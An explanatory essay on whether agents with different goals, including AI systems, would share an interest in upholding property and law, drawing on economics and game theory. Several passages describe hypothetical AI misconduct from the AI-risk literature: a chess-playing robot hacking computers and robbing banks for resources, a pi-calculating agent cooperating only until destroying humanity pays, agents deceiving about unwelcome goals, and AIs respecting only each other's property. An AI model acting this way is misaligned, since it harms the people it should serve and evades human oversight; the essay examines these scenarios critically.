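# Would agents with different goals all have reason to uphold the rule of law?

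## What would it mean for agents with different goals to share an interest in law?

Economists have long explained property and courts by the interests of the people who live under them. Benson's *Economic Freedom and the Evolution of Law* recounts the philosopher David Hume's observation in 1751 that people make rules mainly because they want to be better off and goods are scarce. A more recent claim goes further, holding that nearly all rational agents, whatever their goals, would avoid undermining property rights and legal institutions, because long plans depend on predictable rules. An agent that wants to build cathedrals and one that wants to count grains of sand could both have reason to avoid undermining the courts, even if they agreed on nothing else. Most current debate over the claim concerns artificial agents, since engineers may build machines whose goals nobody fully chose. The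 reasoning applies equally to people, firms and governments, and much of the evidence comes from them.

The economist Robin Hanson gave an early version of the argument that agents with different goals share an interest in law in 2009. He had asked his students what sort of robots they would like to live among, and most wanted weak robots that were short-lived, easily killed and had no values of their own. Experts at a workshop around the same time accepted powerful robots but insisted that they have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed the main point. Suppose someone must leave home and choose another country. She would ask whether people there would pay for her skills, whether goods were cheap, and whether she would be safe from theft and violence, rather than read surveys of the inhabitants' values. If she were retiring, her skills would matter less, but safety would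 matter just as much. People living beside machines far more capable than themselves would be in the retiree's position, with little labour to sell and some savings to live on. Hanson concluded that, in the long run, a law everyone can accept matters more than agreement about values.

The comparison is a good one, but the retiree has the advantage of picking a country where the law already works and protects newcomers. Hanson himself stated the matching condition, that the machines would have to keep the peace with people under the same law they use among themselves. He also wrote of wanting law-abiding robots much as a country might want law-abiding immigrants. He treats respect for law as a trait that somebody selects for, rather than deriving it from the robots' own goals.

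Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, tries to derive a shared interest in law. He starts from two reasons one agent might do what another wants: it may share the other's values, or the other may pay it. An agent that cares only about paperclips can take a job and spend its wages on paperclips. Barnett gives several reasons why it would not steal instead. Attempts to seize power often fail and leave the agent worse off, and fighting wastes resources that trade would preserve. His most distinctive reason is that stealing people's wealth would damage the rule of law, which many agents would probably act together to defend because they need a stable environment in which to plan and keep the peace. He adds that agents who expect newer ones to overtake them would not want to set a precedent for robbing agents that have become obsolete. Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property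 rights* also argues from this fear of being robbed next.

Barnett makes this claim about many agents, but not all. He allows that some cultural assimilation may still be necessary, and he excludes agents that value theft for its own sake. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) used the argument to propose that governments grant AI agents certain legal freedoms, so that agents with unwelcome goals can pursue them openly and have less reason to deceive.

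### The terms of the claim

The rule of law here means well-defined property and contract rights, broad access to them, and predictable rules that courts apply evenly to settle disputes. A farmer has it if she can sue the governor over a stolen harvest and win under the same rule the governor would have used against her. Economists often mean something narrower. Hoff and Stiglitz (2004), in *The Transition Process in Postcommunist Societies*, use the phrase as a synonym for secure property rights. That usage leaves out broad access, which Hanson's retiree needs most. A state can perfectly protect the estates of twenty families and leave everyone else open to plunder.

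Property is a right that a legal order recognises, while possession is physical control. A stolen bicycle is in the thief's possession but is still the owner's property. The economist Hodgson complains that leading accounts of the "economics of property rights" concentrate on possession and play down legitimate legal rights. The distinction matters to whether agents with different goals share an interest in law. Any agent with a use for resources wants to possess them, but wanting property means wanting other agents to recognise one's title. An agent strong enough to hold whatever it takes may have little use for that recognition.

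Expropriation means taking property without the owner's consent or fair payment, by force or by official act. A government that seizes an oilfield without paying and a burglar who empties a house both expropriate the owners.

An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which no agent gains by changing its own behaviour alone. If everyone drives on the left, for example, no driver gains by moving to the right. An equilibrium can be dreadful for everyone in it, so showing that all agents would prefer a lawful world doesn't show that they would end up in one.

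An agent's discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff next period is worth to it now. More patient agents have higher discount factors. To an agent with a discount factor of 0.9, 100 coins next year are worth 90 today, and 100 coins the year after are worth 81 today.

### Interests that follow from almost any goal

The usual explanation of why agents with unrelated goals would share interests comes from the literature on AI risk, where it is a reason for alarm. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies unless their designers explicitly counteracted them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalized this idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some things raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal across a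 wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Such things are convergent interests. Bostrom's examples are survival, keeping one's final goals intact, better reasoning, better technology, and resources.

Lawful conduct can also be a convergent goal. Bostrom says in a footnote that nobody has a "drive" to fill out a tax return, yet filing taxes may be a fairly convergent goal for people in modern societies because it avoids trouble that would interfere with their other aims. The poet and the property developer both file because there is a tax office. Without it, they would no longer share an interest in filing, even though their goals had not changed.

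Of the items on the list, resources give an agent the least clear reason to support law, because it can get them by taking them. Omohundro gives the example of a robot built to win as many chess games as possible. More computing power would help it, as would money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, says that more resources help with almost any goal, and that such an agent has no prior concern for whom it hurts in getting them. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, lists trade as one way to get resources that others hold, alongside "manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". He argues that people should give the machines cooperative goals and also build a legal and enforcement structure around them, like the one that usually keeps human sociopaths from doing harm. Barnett and Omohundro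 start from much the same picture of a goal-directed agent, but Barnett expects the agent's goals to lead it to support law, while Omohundro expects those goals to make law necessary.

A simple model helps show why the general thesis cannot settle this. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) represents ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing its utility function (a score for each possible outcome) at random, so that every outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite. Roughly, something is a convergent goal if an agent with a random utility function is more likely than not to pursue it. In a small case of this kind, one road leads only to outcome *a*, and a second lets the agent choose later between *b* and *c*. Leaving ties aside, each outcome has a one-in-three chance of being the agent's favourite, so the agent takes the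 second road with probability 2/3, and keeping options open is convergent. But if one road leads to a choice between *a* and *b*, and the other to a choice between *c* and *d*, the agent is equally likely to take either, so the model does not predict which it will choose.

Tarsney proves the general result that no convergent goal ranks every pair of options an agent might face. Obeying the law and plundering will often be an unranked pair. Plunder increases what an agent can do this year, but a ruined legal order may reduce what it can do in ten years. Which effect is larger depends on the circumstances and often on the agent's goal. Tarsney also finds that convergence predicts behaviour better for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. This does little to support Barnett's argument, because those agents least need other agents' recognition.

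Two other philosophers, J. Dmitri Gallow and David Thorstad, doubt the case for convergent power-seeking. Gallow accepts that some convergent goals exist but does not count power among them, and Thorstad argues that the formal theorems offered in support don't prove as much as their defenders need. If they are right, there is less reason to fear that agents with different goals would all steal, and also less reason to hope that they would all obey the law, if that hope likewise depends on predicting what an agent will want without knowing its goals.

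### Obeying, wanting others to obey, and defending a stranger

"An agent has an interest in the rule of law" may mean any of three things, and much of the argument's appeal comes from shifting between these meanings.

Sharing an interest in law may mean that each agent obeys when obeying serves its own goals. This kind of shared interest, compliance, is the easiest to arrange. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes company-like bodies, "A-corps", through which AI agents would hold property. The agents would need property to accomplish anything, so a court that could confiscate it would give them a reason to behave. *AI Rights for Human Safety* also relies on incentives, arguing that giving AIs rights to contract, own property and sue would make peaceful trade the better strategy for both people and AIs. Such compliance lasts only as long as the incentive does. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants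 only to calculate digits of pi and cooperates because doing so yields digits. It stops cooperating once it expects to get more digits by destroying humanity.

An interest in law may also mean wanting others to obey it. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes AI agents as "consumers of law". In its example, agents run a startup company. One negotiates a licence to use other firms' inventions, and another may go to court when an investor demands a larger share than the contract allows. The second agent wants the contract to bind the investor, but that does not show that it would honour a contract it found inconvenient.

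Sharing an interest in law may instead mean that an agent will accept a loss to defend a third party's rights. Barnett's argument requires this meaning, because the people whose savings are at stake are third parties to most of the agents who are supposed to coordinate on their behalf.

A small example separates the three. Agents A, B and C want ships, theorems and gardens respectively. Each produces 20 units a year of goods that all of them can use. Any agent can raid either of the others, and a raid brings the raider 4 units and costs the victim 6, because some goods break on the way. There is no court. A's total for the year depends on who raids whom:

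| Conduct | A's total |
|---|---|
| Nobody raids | 20 |
| A raids B and C, who raid nobody | 28 |
| All three raid each other | 16 |
| B and C raid everyone; A raids nobody | 8 |

A strongly wants B and C to keep to the rules, because it gains 12 units when they do (28 rather than 16 if A raids, 20 rather than 8 if it doesn't). But A also gains 8 units by raiding, whatever B and C do, so it would vote for a law against raiding and then break it. B and C have the same payoffs. In a single year, the only equilibrium is therefore for everyone to raid, though each agent would have 4 more units if nobody did.

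Now suppose B raids C and leaves A alone. A still has its 20 units and could prevent the raid by spending 1 unit on a guard. The guard would save C 6 units but leave A with 19, so an agent that cares only about ships would not post one. If a court reliably fines raiders 5 units a raid, raiding loses money and A complies, but A still has no reason to spend a unit on C's behalf.

A would post the guard if the raid on C would harm A's own interests. A might buy timber from C, and the raid would hold up its ships. Or B, having got away with one raid, might come for A next year. With a discount factor of 0.9, A would lose 5.4 units in today's terms to a raid next year, so the guard is worth posting if it lowers the chance of that raid by more than about 19 percentage points. Defending a stranger can therefore be rational, but the reasons are trade and precedent, which vary from case to case. In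 *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares deny that these reasons would favour people, since AIs could respect one another's property and ignore everyone else's.

Even agents who would gain from the rule of law may not press for it. When Russia handed state firms to private owners in the 1990s, many observers expected the new owners to support the rule of law, but *After the Big Bang?* (Hoff and Stiglitz 2004) reports that they did not. In Hoff and Stiglitz's model, owners who are unsure what legal regime is coming may strip assets, which means taking value out of an enterprise instead of investing in it. Once they have done so, they can acquire an interest in prolonging lawlessness. This can occur even where the rule of law is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other arrangement would make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. The model shows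 that agents can stand to gain from the rule of law without demanding it, though it cannot establish why Russia's owners behaved as they did.

The full claim, then, needs a good deal more than the premise that planners like predictability. It depends on the answers to these questions:

1. Does an agent with long plans gain more from secure property than it could gain by taking?
2. Can agents hold one another to the rules if no authority stands above them?
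3. Does patience make an agent keep the peace, or strike early and enjoy the winnings for longer?
4. For how many goals is lawful conduct really the better means?
5. What would restrain an agent that could defeat all the others?
6. Would agents who respect each other's property also respect the property of those who cannot hit back?
7. Will those who benefit from the law pay to maintain it?

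## What do secure property and predictable rules give an agent that plans ahead?

Suppose a farmer has 100 coins to invest. Barley would return 120 coins after a year, and an orchard would return 300 after ten. She discounts the future at 5% a year. Dividing each return by 1.05 for every year of waiting makes the barley worth about 114 coins today and the orchard about 184. Both are worth planting, but the orchard is a much better investment.

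Suppose there is also a 10% chance each year that somebody seizes whatever she has planted. The barley has to survive one year, so its value falls by a tenth, to about 103. The orchard has to survive ten years, and its chance of doing so is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so its value falls to about 64. Only the barley still covers its cost. The orchard stops being worth planting once the yearly risk passes about 6%, while the barley is worth planting up to a risk of 12.5%. Insecurity therefore makes a patient agent behave like an impatient one. At a 10% risk, the farmer makes the same choices as someone with safe property and a discount rate of nearly 17%.

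This arithmetic is the same whatever the farmer wants the coins for, but it changes with how long her plans take. An agent that only grows barley loses 11 coins to the risk, so it would pay little to remove that risk.

Predictability has value apart from security. Suppose the farmer could plant her orchard on the hill or by the river, and the governor will take one of the two sites for a fort before the ten years are up. If he is equally likely to take either site, the orchard is worth half of 184 coins, or 92, wherever she puts it, so she shouldn't plant. If a published rule reserves riverside land for forts, she plants on the hill and comes out 84 coins ahead. The governor takes just as much land in both cases. A planner can therefore do well even under a harsh rule if it can foresee what the rule will affect and avoid it.

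Predictability matters most in dealings with strangers. In *Institutions*, North (1991) describes institutions as constraints that people devise, from taboos to constitutions, to create order and reduce uncertainty in exchange. Villagers who know one another can trade with little formal law, but a merchant who sends a cargo overseas can't watch his agent, may not know the buyer and may lose the ship to pirates. Merchants coped by employing relatives, paying for protection and setting up their own courts, but as trade grew and became more impersonal, these arrangements were no longer enough. Lenders are especially exposed because they hand over money now and wait to be repaid. North holds that a capital market will not develop where rulers can seize assets at will.

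Poor institutions also affect what people invest in. In the bazaar economies North discusses, nobody publishes prices, and weights and measures are only partly standard. Traders prosper by haggling well and knowing more than the other party, so they invest in learning to do both.

### The cost of guarding and grabbing

When property is insecure, agents also spend resources on taking things and on stopping others from taking them. The economist Jack Hirshleifer treated this as a basic choice between producing and appropriating. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) work through a standard version of his model in *Economics of Conflict*, and they credit Trygve Haavelmo with the first model of this kind, from 1954.

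Take two identical agents with 100 units of resources each. An agent can turn a unit into arms or into one unit of goods. All the goods go into a common pot, and each agent receives a share of the pot equal to its share of the arms. If the agents spend *G₁* and *G₂* on arms, agent 1 receives

*V₁* = *G₁*/(*G₁* + *G₂*) × (200 − *G₁* − *G₂*) = 200*G₁*/(*G₁* + *G₂*) − *G₁*.

Another unit of arms gives agent 1 a larger share of a smaller pot. It keeps adding arms until one more unit would no longer increase what it gets, which happens when 200*G₂*/(*G₁* + *G₂*)² = 1. Because the agents are identical, they choose the same amount *G*, and the condition becomes 200*G*/(4*G*²) = 1, so *G* = 50. Each agent spends half its resources on arms. The pot holds 100 units instead of 200, so each agent gets 50 instead of the 100 it would have had if neither had armed.

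| Arms of agent 1 and agent 2 | Goods in the pot | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 and 0 | 199 | 199 | 0 |
| 10 and 10 | 180 | 90 | 90 |
| 35 and 10 | 155 | 121 | 34 |
| 50 and 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

Both agents would prefer the top row to the bottom one, but they can't stay there, because an agent with a single unit of arms takes everything from an unarmed opponent. A deal to hold arms at 10 units each fails for a similar reason, because an agent that secretly goes up to 35 raises its income from 90 to 121. The problem is worse with more agents. If ten identical agents compete for one pot, then by the same calculation each spends 90 of its 100 units on arms, since an agent that produces less bears only a tenth of the loss.

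Two agents could waste half of what they have on arms without ever fighting. Skaperdas (2005) points out in *Anarchy* that war destroys goods and its outcome is uncertain, so two armed agents will often do better to divide the pot peacefully. But the division reflects what each could win by force, so they still buy arms.

The figure of one half follows from the model's assumptions and is not an estimate. World military spending in 2023 was about 2.3% of world output, according to Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*. That excludes police, locks and lawsuits, but it is far below 50%. Most of what people own is not in a common pot, and arms may be less decisive than the model assumes. Garfinkel and Skaperdas represent decisiveness by a number *m*, and each agent spends *m*/(*m* + 1) of its resources on arms, which is one half when *m* is 1, as in the example, and one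 third when *m* is 0.5. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, argues that a world without any higher authority can last only if additional fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and incomes stay above what the contestants need to survive. Otherwise it gives way to disorder or to an organised system such as a hierarchy.

The example also relies on arms that serve equally well for attack and defence. Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, treat weapons and fortifications separately and consider a possible equilibrium in which nobody makes weapons and all property is secure. Where fortifications are effective and take few resources to build, then, agents may get much of the benefit of secure property without a court.

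### Agents that do better without secure property

Two identical agents would both gain if something made their property safe, but when one agent is much more productive than the other, the less productive one can do better without secure property. Suppose agent 1 can make four units of goods from each unit of resources, while agent 2 still makes one. With secure property they would have 400 and 100. In the contest, agent 2 gives up only one unit of goods for each unit of arms, so it puts about 83 of its 100 units of resources into arms. Agent 1 puts in about 42. Total output falls to 250, of which agent 2 takes two thirds, or 167, and agent 1 gets 83.

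Agent 2 is 67 units better off than it would be under secure property. In this version of the model, with equal starting resources, the less productive agent gains from insecurity once the other is about 2.3 times as productive. Skaperdas sees a parallel in the steppe peoples who repeatedly conquered richer settled states, though he warns that the less productive side is not always the more powerful one, in theory or in history.

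This is a serious problem for the view that nearly all rational agents want secure property, because agent 2 may plan very far ahead and still prefer to live by taking. Both sides would benefit from a deal in which neither armed. They would produce 500 between them, and agent 1 could hand over 100 and keep 300, leaving agent 2 with 200. But once agent 2 had given up its arms, agent 1 would have no reason to go on paying. Economists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit everyone fails because one party cannot bind itself to keep it.

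The prospect of trade may not help either. In *Insecure Property and the Efficiency of Exchange*, Skaperdas and Syropoulos consider two agents who both claim the same piece of land. Each arms to win a share of it, and they arm more heavily if they also expect to trade afterwards, because arms then strengthen their positions in bargaining over everything they produce. When the agents are identical, and so have nothing to gain from trading, the extra arms leave both worse off. Open trade is better for both only if the gains from it outweigh this loss. In arguing that agents would sooner trade than fight, Barnett tends to assume that those gains are large and that the agents can collect them without first arming.

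### When are property rights worth creating?

Surveying land, settling claims and keeping out trespassers take money and effort, and are sometimes not worth it. In *Toward a Theory of Property Rights*, Demsetz (1967) proposes that property rights develop when the gains from making people bear the consequences of their actions come to exceed the cost of doing so.

His main example is hunting among the Montagnais, who lived in the country around Quebec. A hunter who kills a beaver leaves fewer for everyone else, but he has little reason to spare it if the next hunter can take it. While people hunted for food and a few furs for their families, this did little harm. A missionary's account of a winter spent with them in 1633–34 contains no sign of private hunting land. Then European traders began buying furs. Beavers became more valuable, hunting increased, and hunters had more reason to protect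 the stock. By 1723 they were marking off their grounds by cutting their crests into trees, and by the middle of the century the territories were fairly stable. Some families divided their land into quarters and hunted a different one each year, with a reserve in the middle for bad seasons. Under the rules, a starving hunter could kill and eat another's beaver if he left the fur and the tail.

No such system developed on the southwestern plains, where the animals had less commercial value and wandered over great distances, so boundaries would have taken more effort to maintain and protected less. Demsetz takes this contrast as support for his theory. It is suggestive but rests on a handful of cases, and he concedes that a rigorous test would need much more. A benefit to the group also doesn't explain how its members agreed on the boundaries, or why each member respected the others'.

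The theory also doesn't settle who the owners will be. Demsetz applies it to slavery. If the law gives workers title to their own labour, an employer has to pay for it. If a slave owner holds the title and slaves may buy their freedom, the owner has to consider what they would pay. Demsetz argues that somebody takes the cost of the labour into account in both cases, and that the cases differ in how wealth is distributed. Rights can thus be clear, secure and tradable while some people are the property of others. Such an order would suit a slave owner who plans far ahead, but it would not be the rule of law in the sense that matters to Hanson's retiree, because it lacks broad access.

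### Evidence from farms, regions and a revolution

Farming in Akwapim, Ghana, provides a close test of the investment argument. Farmers there restore the soil by leaving plots fallow (unplanted for a time). This is an investment because they give up a harvest now for better ones later, but an empty plot is also easier for somebody else to claim. Goldstein and Udry (2008) report in *The Profits of Power* that people with powerful positions in the local political hierarchy have more secure rights to their land, invest more in its fertility and get substantially higher output.

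Goldstein and Udry also compare plots farmed by the same person, and find that people invest more in the plots where their own claim is more secure. Differences in wealth or skill between powerful people and others don't easily explain this pattern, since a farmer has the same wealth and skill on every plot. People outside the networks of power are also much more likely to lose their land while it lies fallow, according to *The Profits of Power*.

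This is good evidence that security encourages investment. It is weaker evidence that everyone has reason to uphold the rule of law, because the well-connected farmers of Akwapim had security without it. They could let their fields rest while their neighbours could not, and nothing in these findings suggests that the neighbours' losses made the well-connected farmers invest less.

Skaperdas and Vaidya describe a study by the economist Paolo Pinotti of Apulia and Basilicata, two regions of southern Italy where mafia activity suddenly intensified. Pinotti compared them with a "synthetic control", a weighted mixture of other regions chosen to resemble the two before the change. From 1975 to 2007, output per person was 16% lower than in the comparison, and the loss came through a fall in private investment, as the orchard example would predict. But organised crime brings violence and corrupt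 government as well as extortion, so the 16% loss can't be attributed to insecure property alone.

Guive Assadi relies on a much more extreme case, the Soviet policy known as War Communism. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned food from the peasants and suppressed private trade. Assadi argues that economic activity collapses when a government abolishes property rights, and he notes that Lenin retreated from the policy within a few years. The mechanism is plausible, since a peasant who expects officials to take whatever his family doesn't eat has little reason to grow a surplus.

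It is much harder to establish how much of Russia's collapse was due to expropriation. The country had just been through the First World War and was fighting a civil war, as Assadi acknowledges. Civil wars do great economic damage even where nobody is trying to abolish property. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite one study of 115 conflicts of several kinds over 75 years, which puts the loss from civil wars at about 20% of output. Other estimates of the average run from 9.1% to 17.5%, and one for Burundi's civil war reaches 34% of income per person a year. Because the estimates vary so much, one can't subtract the damage of a typical civil war from Russia's total loss and attribute the rest to expropriation. The timing of the recovery doesn't help much either, because the fighting died down at about the time the government allowed private trade again, and either change could explain it. Comparing districts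 that saw similar fighting but different levels of requisitioning would be far more informative.

Even without the war, this case would be weak evidence of what happens when agents rob one group and leave everyone else's property alone. The Bolsheviks attacked private ownership and trade across the whole economy, and in their 1919 platform they looked forward to abolishing money. Few owners could have thought the policy was aimed only at others.

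### Wanting one's own property respected

The farmer with the orchard wants other people to leave it alone, but she may still gain by taking what belongs to them, like the agent that would vote for a law against raiding and then break it. Skaperdas likewise points out that, in economic theory generally, an agent that pursues only its material interest will use force whenever it gains by doing so.

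The farmer could lose by stealing if theft put her own orchard at greater risk. Suppose the orchard is perfectly safe, which makes it worth 184 coins to her, and she can steal goods worth 60 coins from a neighbour. She gains from the theft unless it raises the yearly risk to her orchard from zero to more than about 3.9%. If she had no orchard, or if her neighbours had no way to retaliate and nobody else cared, she would lose nothing by stealing. Her interest in secure property gives her a reason not to steal only to the extent that other agents make the safety of her property depend on how she treats theirs.

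## What keeps agents to the rules when no one stands above them?

A farmer doesn't need a court to give her neighbour a reason not to steal from her orchard, as long as they will go on living side by side. She can leave his barn alone unless he steals from her, and steal from him if he does. Whether that threat is enough depends on how much he would gain from a theft and how much he cares about later years.

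Game theorists model this with the prisoner's dilemma. Each year two agents choose whether to raid each other or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3 units (*R*). If both raid, each gets 1 (*P*). If only one raids, it gets 5 (*T*) and its victim gets nothing. In a single year, each agent does better by raiding, whatever the other does, so both raid and each gets 1.

Now suppose they meet every year with no known end, and each follows a policy called grim trigger: it holds back until the other raids, and then raids every year from then on. Write δ for the discount factor. Against such an opponent, holding back for ever is worth

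*R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* + … = *R*/(1 − δ).

Raiding brings *T* this year and *P* in every later year, which is worth

*T* + δ*P* + δ²*P* + … = *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ).

Restraint therefore pays when *R*/(1 − δ) ≥ *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With these payoffs the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. Each of the agents that wanted ships, theorems and gardens could get 28 units by raiding the other two, 20 if nobody raided and 16 if everybody did, so their threshold is higher, at (28 − 20)/(28 − 16), or about 0.67. With a discount factor of 0.9, they could all keep the peace.

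The condition doesn't depend on what the agents want the units for, which makes it the best support game theory offers for an interest in law that agents with different goals could share. But it does depend on the agents meeting again. If there is an even chance each year that they never will, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 behaves as if the factor were 0.45, and raids. The condition also depends on the size of the prize. Raising *T* from 5 to 25 lifts the threshold to about 0.92, so an agent that has passed up small prizes for thirty years may still raid for a large one. And if one raid would leave the victim unable to hit back, there is no threat of retaliation to deter it.

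Groups can use the same threat. In their draft *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, de Figueiredo and Weingast (1997) use an earlier model in which each of *n* states can pay 1 unit into a common fund. The fund multiplies the money by some number *b* and divides it equally among all the states, whether or not they paid. Under grim trigger, the states keep paying if their discount factor δ is at least (1 − *b*/*n*)/(*b* − *b*/*n*). If the fund doubles the money, the threshold is 0.25 for three states and 0.44 for ten, and it never reaches 0.5 however many join. If the fund multiplies it by only 1.2, the threshold for ten states is about 0.81. Large groups can thus cooperate without a ruler when cooperation is very productive and everyone can see who has failed to pay. De Figueiredo and Weingast note that cooperation is harder when they can't. Under grim trigger, one mistaken accusation would also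 end cooperation for good.

### What patience makes possible

Agents patient enough to meet the threshold can keep the peace, but they can also sustain many other outcomes. Under the folk theorem, almost any feasible division of the payoffs can be an equilibrium if agents are patient enough and each gets more than it could guarantee itself alone.

Suppose the same two agents follow a pattern in which B raids A every second year and A never raids. If either departs from it, both raid forever after.

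| Arrangement | A's yearly average | B's yearly average | Lowest discount factor that sustains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both raid every year | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both hold back every year | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| B raids every second year, A never | 1.5 | 4 | 0.84 |

A puts up with this because 1.5 units a year is better than the 1 it would get from endless raiding. A is most tempted to rebel in a peaceful year, when it could raid B for 5 and then get 1 in every later year. With a discount factor of 0.9, rebelling is worth 14 units today, while continuing to pay tribute is worth 15.8. With a discount factor of 0.6, A would rebel, but the two could still settle on mutual restraint. The extra patience therefore makes the unequal arrangement possible as well as mutual restraint.

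A long plan gives an agent a high discount factor, which makes lawful equilibria possible, but also tribute and other forms of extortion. In some models patience even leads to war. This is a serious problem for the claim that long plans lead agents to law. Putting an enforcer above the agents doesn't solve it. When de Figueiredo and Weingast add a central government that can punish states for shirking, they find that any division of the gains between the centre and the states can be an equilibrium.

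The agents are then in a coordination game with several possible equilibria, in which each does best by matching what it expects the others to do. They tend to settle on a focal point, the equilibrium they expect one another to choose because it stands out. Patience doesn't explain why the focal point would be equal rights for everyone, so Barnett still needs a reason.

### Ownership as a convention

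Respect for ownership may be a convention of this kind. The biologist John Maynard Smith and his colleagues developed the hawk-dove game to explain why animals often settle disputes without a serious fight, and the economist Robert Sugden later applied it to human property. For example, two agents might both want a field worth 4 units. Each can act as a hawk or a dove. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, while a dove gives way to a hawk and splits the field with another dove. When two hawks fight, each is equally likely to win, and the injured one loses 10 units.

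| An agent gets | against a hawk | against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| playing hawk | −3 | 4 |
| playing dove | 0 | 2 |

If the agents cannot tell who should yield, they settle into playing hawk 40% of the time and average 1.2 units each. They do better with a rule that biologists call the "bourgeois" strategy, which is to play hawk if you were there first and dove if you have just arrived. An agent that is the owner half the time then averages 2 units. An intruder that breaks the rule and fights gets −3 instead of 0, and an owner that breaks it and offers to share gets 2 instead of 4. Neither gains by breaking the rule, so it holds without a court to enforce it.

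But the opposite rule passes the same test. If owners always give way and intruders always fight, an owner that resists gets −3 instead of 0, and an intruder that offers to share gets 2 instead of 4. In general, according to lecture notes from the University of Helsinki (2011), both rules are stable whenever the harm from an injury is greater than the value of the field. If the field is worth more, everybody fights and neither rule is stable.

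Under the reverse rule, nobody would plant an orchard, since the next passer-by could take it. Such a bad convention can still be stable, because an agent that starts defending its field among neighbours who expect to take it only gets hurt. Biologists rarely see the reverse rule in nature, and to explain why, they have looked for factors that the simple game leaves out. *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited*, for example, shows that occasional confusion over who owns what can widen the range of conditions in which respect for owners is stable.

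Sugden argued that people respect possession because it stands out. Everyone can see who is already in the field, and the rule extends easily to new kinds of property. *Possession is nine tenths of the law* (2021) supports him with a laboratory version of the game. People coordinated only on respecting the possessor, never on the reverse, and did so best when the possessor had earned the position. But they had grown up with property, so the result doesn't show that agents with no such history would find the same rule obvious.

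The convention also protects much less than the rule of law does. It favours whoever holds the field now, including someone who stole it last year. Agents could also settle disputes by a difference other than possession. If everyone can tell the northern clan from the southern clan, the rule "northerners fight and southerners yield" is just as stable. Whenever the two meet, the northerner gets 4 units and a southerner who yields gets nothing, while a southerner who fights back gets −3. Such a place would have very little fighting and perfectly predictable rules, even though those rules always favoured northerners over southerners.

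### A ruler who divides the people he rules

The agents discussed so far have been about equally strong. No single group can retaliate against a ruler who commands an army, so people can restrain him only by acting together. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats this as a coordination problem among citizens. In his model, a ruler faces two groups, A and B, and can take from one or both. The ruler fails only if both groups resist.

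Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, give a numerical example with a ruler and two groups, A and B. Each time the ruler takes from a group, the group loses 6 units and he gains 3, because half of the wealth is wasted. He can also take from A alone and give B one of the 3 units for not resisting. If resisting costs a group 1 unit, whether or not it succeeds, B gains 1 by keeping quiet and loses 1 by helping A. If they play only once, B keeps quiet, and A, knowing this, doesn't resist alone.

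Repetition can give B a reason to help A. Suppose everyone expects the ruler to take from both groups forever if either ever fails to resist. By helping A, B gives up 2 units now but avoids losing 6 in every later period. That is worth doing if 2 ≤ 6δ/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor, so δ must be at least 1/4, the threshold Cason and Mui report. The ruler foresees that both groups would resist, so he takes from neither. In this equilibrium B would defend a stranger's property because it expects to be robbed if it doesn't.

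The same repeated game has another equilibrium. The ruler takes from A in every period, whatever has happened before, and both groups acquiesce unless he takes from both at once. If B resisted on A's behalf, it would act alone and spend 1 unit without stopping the ruler or changing what happens afterwards. If A resisted alone, it would lose a seventh unit. The ruler keeps 2 units each time, and he can't do better by taking from both groups, because then they would resist. This arrangement can last forever, however patient B is.

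B's position here is a problem for the idea that everyone shares an interest in law. B has secure property and knows exactly what the ruler will do next year. It can plant orchards, like the well-connected farmers of Akwapim, and it collects 1 unit a period that it would lose if A had rights too. Together the two groups and the ruler are 3 units worse off each time, but A bears the whole loss.

Barnett and Assadi both argue that B should worry about being next. Cason and Mui tested a similar idea with students in groups of three, one leader and two responders, using neutral language to describe the choices. In one version, a group continued into another round with probability 7/8, which works like a discount factor of 0.875, far above the threshold of 1/4. Repetition reduced divide-and-conquer compared with one-off play, but leaders still chose it at least half the time in every repeated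 version without communication.

Fear of being next worked partly in the leader's favour. The students who benefited often did resist, and leaders then turned on them. In a set of eight-round games, nine leaders who began with divide-and-conquer met resistance from the beneficiary alone, and eight of them made that person the next victim. Where both responders had resisted, ten of thirteen leaders did the same. A beneficiary who worries about her own future may therefore decide to stay quiet. Beneficiaries resisted significantly more often when Cason and Mui shuffled the responders' labels each round, so that the leader couldn't tell whom to punish. Letting responders exchange private messages about their intentions also cut divide-and-conquer substantially. The stakes were small, and real subjects who resist a ruler risk much more than students do. Even so, the experiment suggests that the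 threat of robbery may not unite its possible victims.

Citizens also need to agree on when to resist. A written constitution can help by making a breach obvious to both groups at once, which is why de Figueiredo and Weingast describe constitutions as coordinating devices. In *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty*, Weingast (2005) observes that such agreements often come out of crises, with England's Glorious Revolution as a main example. That fits the model, since a crisis can break up old expectations. But a constitution needs B's support, and B may prefer its share of the plunder. The political scientist Terry Moe objects more broadly, in *Power and Political Institutions*, that the rational choice theory of institutions is really a theory of cooperation that treats power as peripheral.

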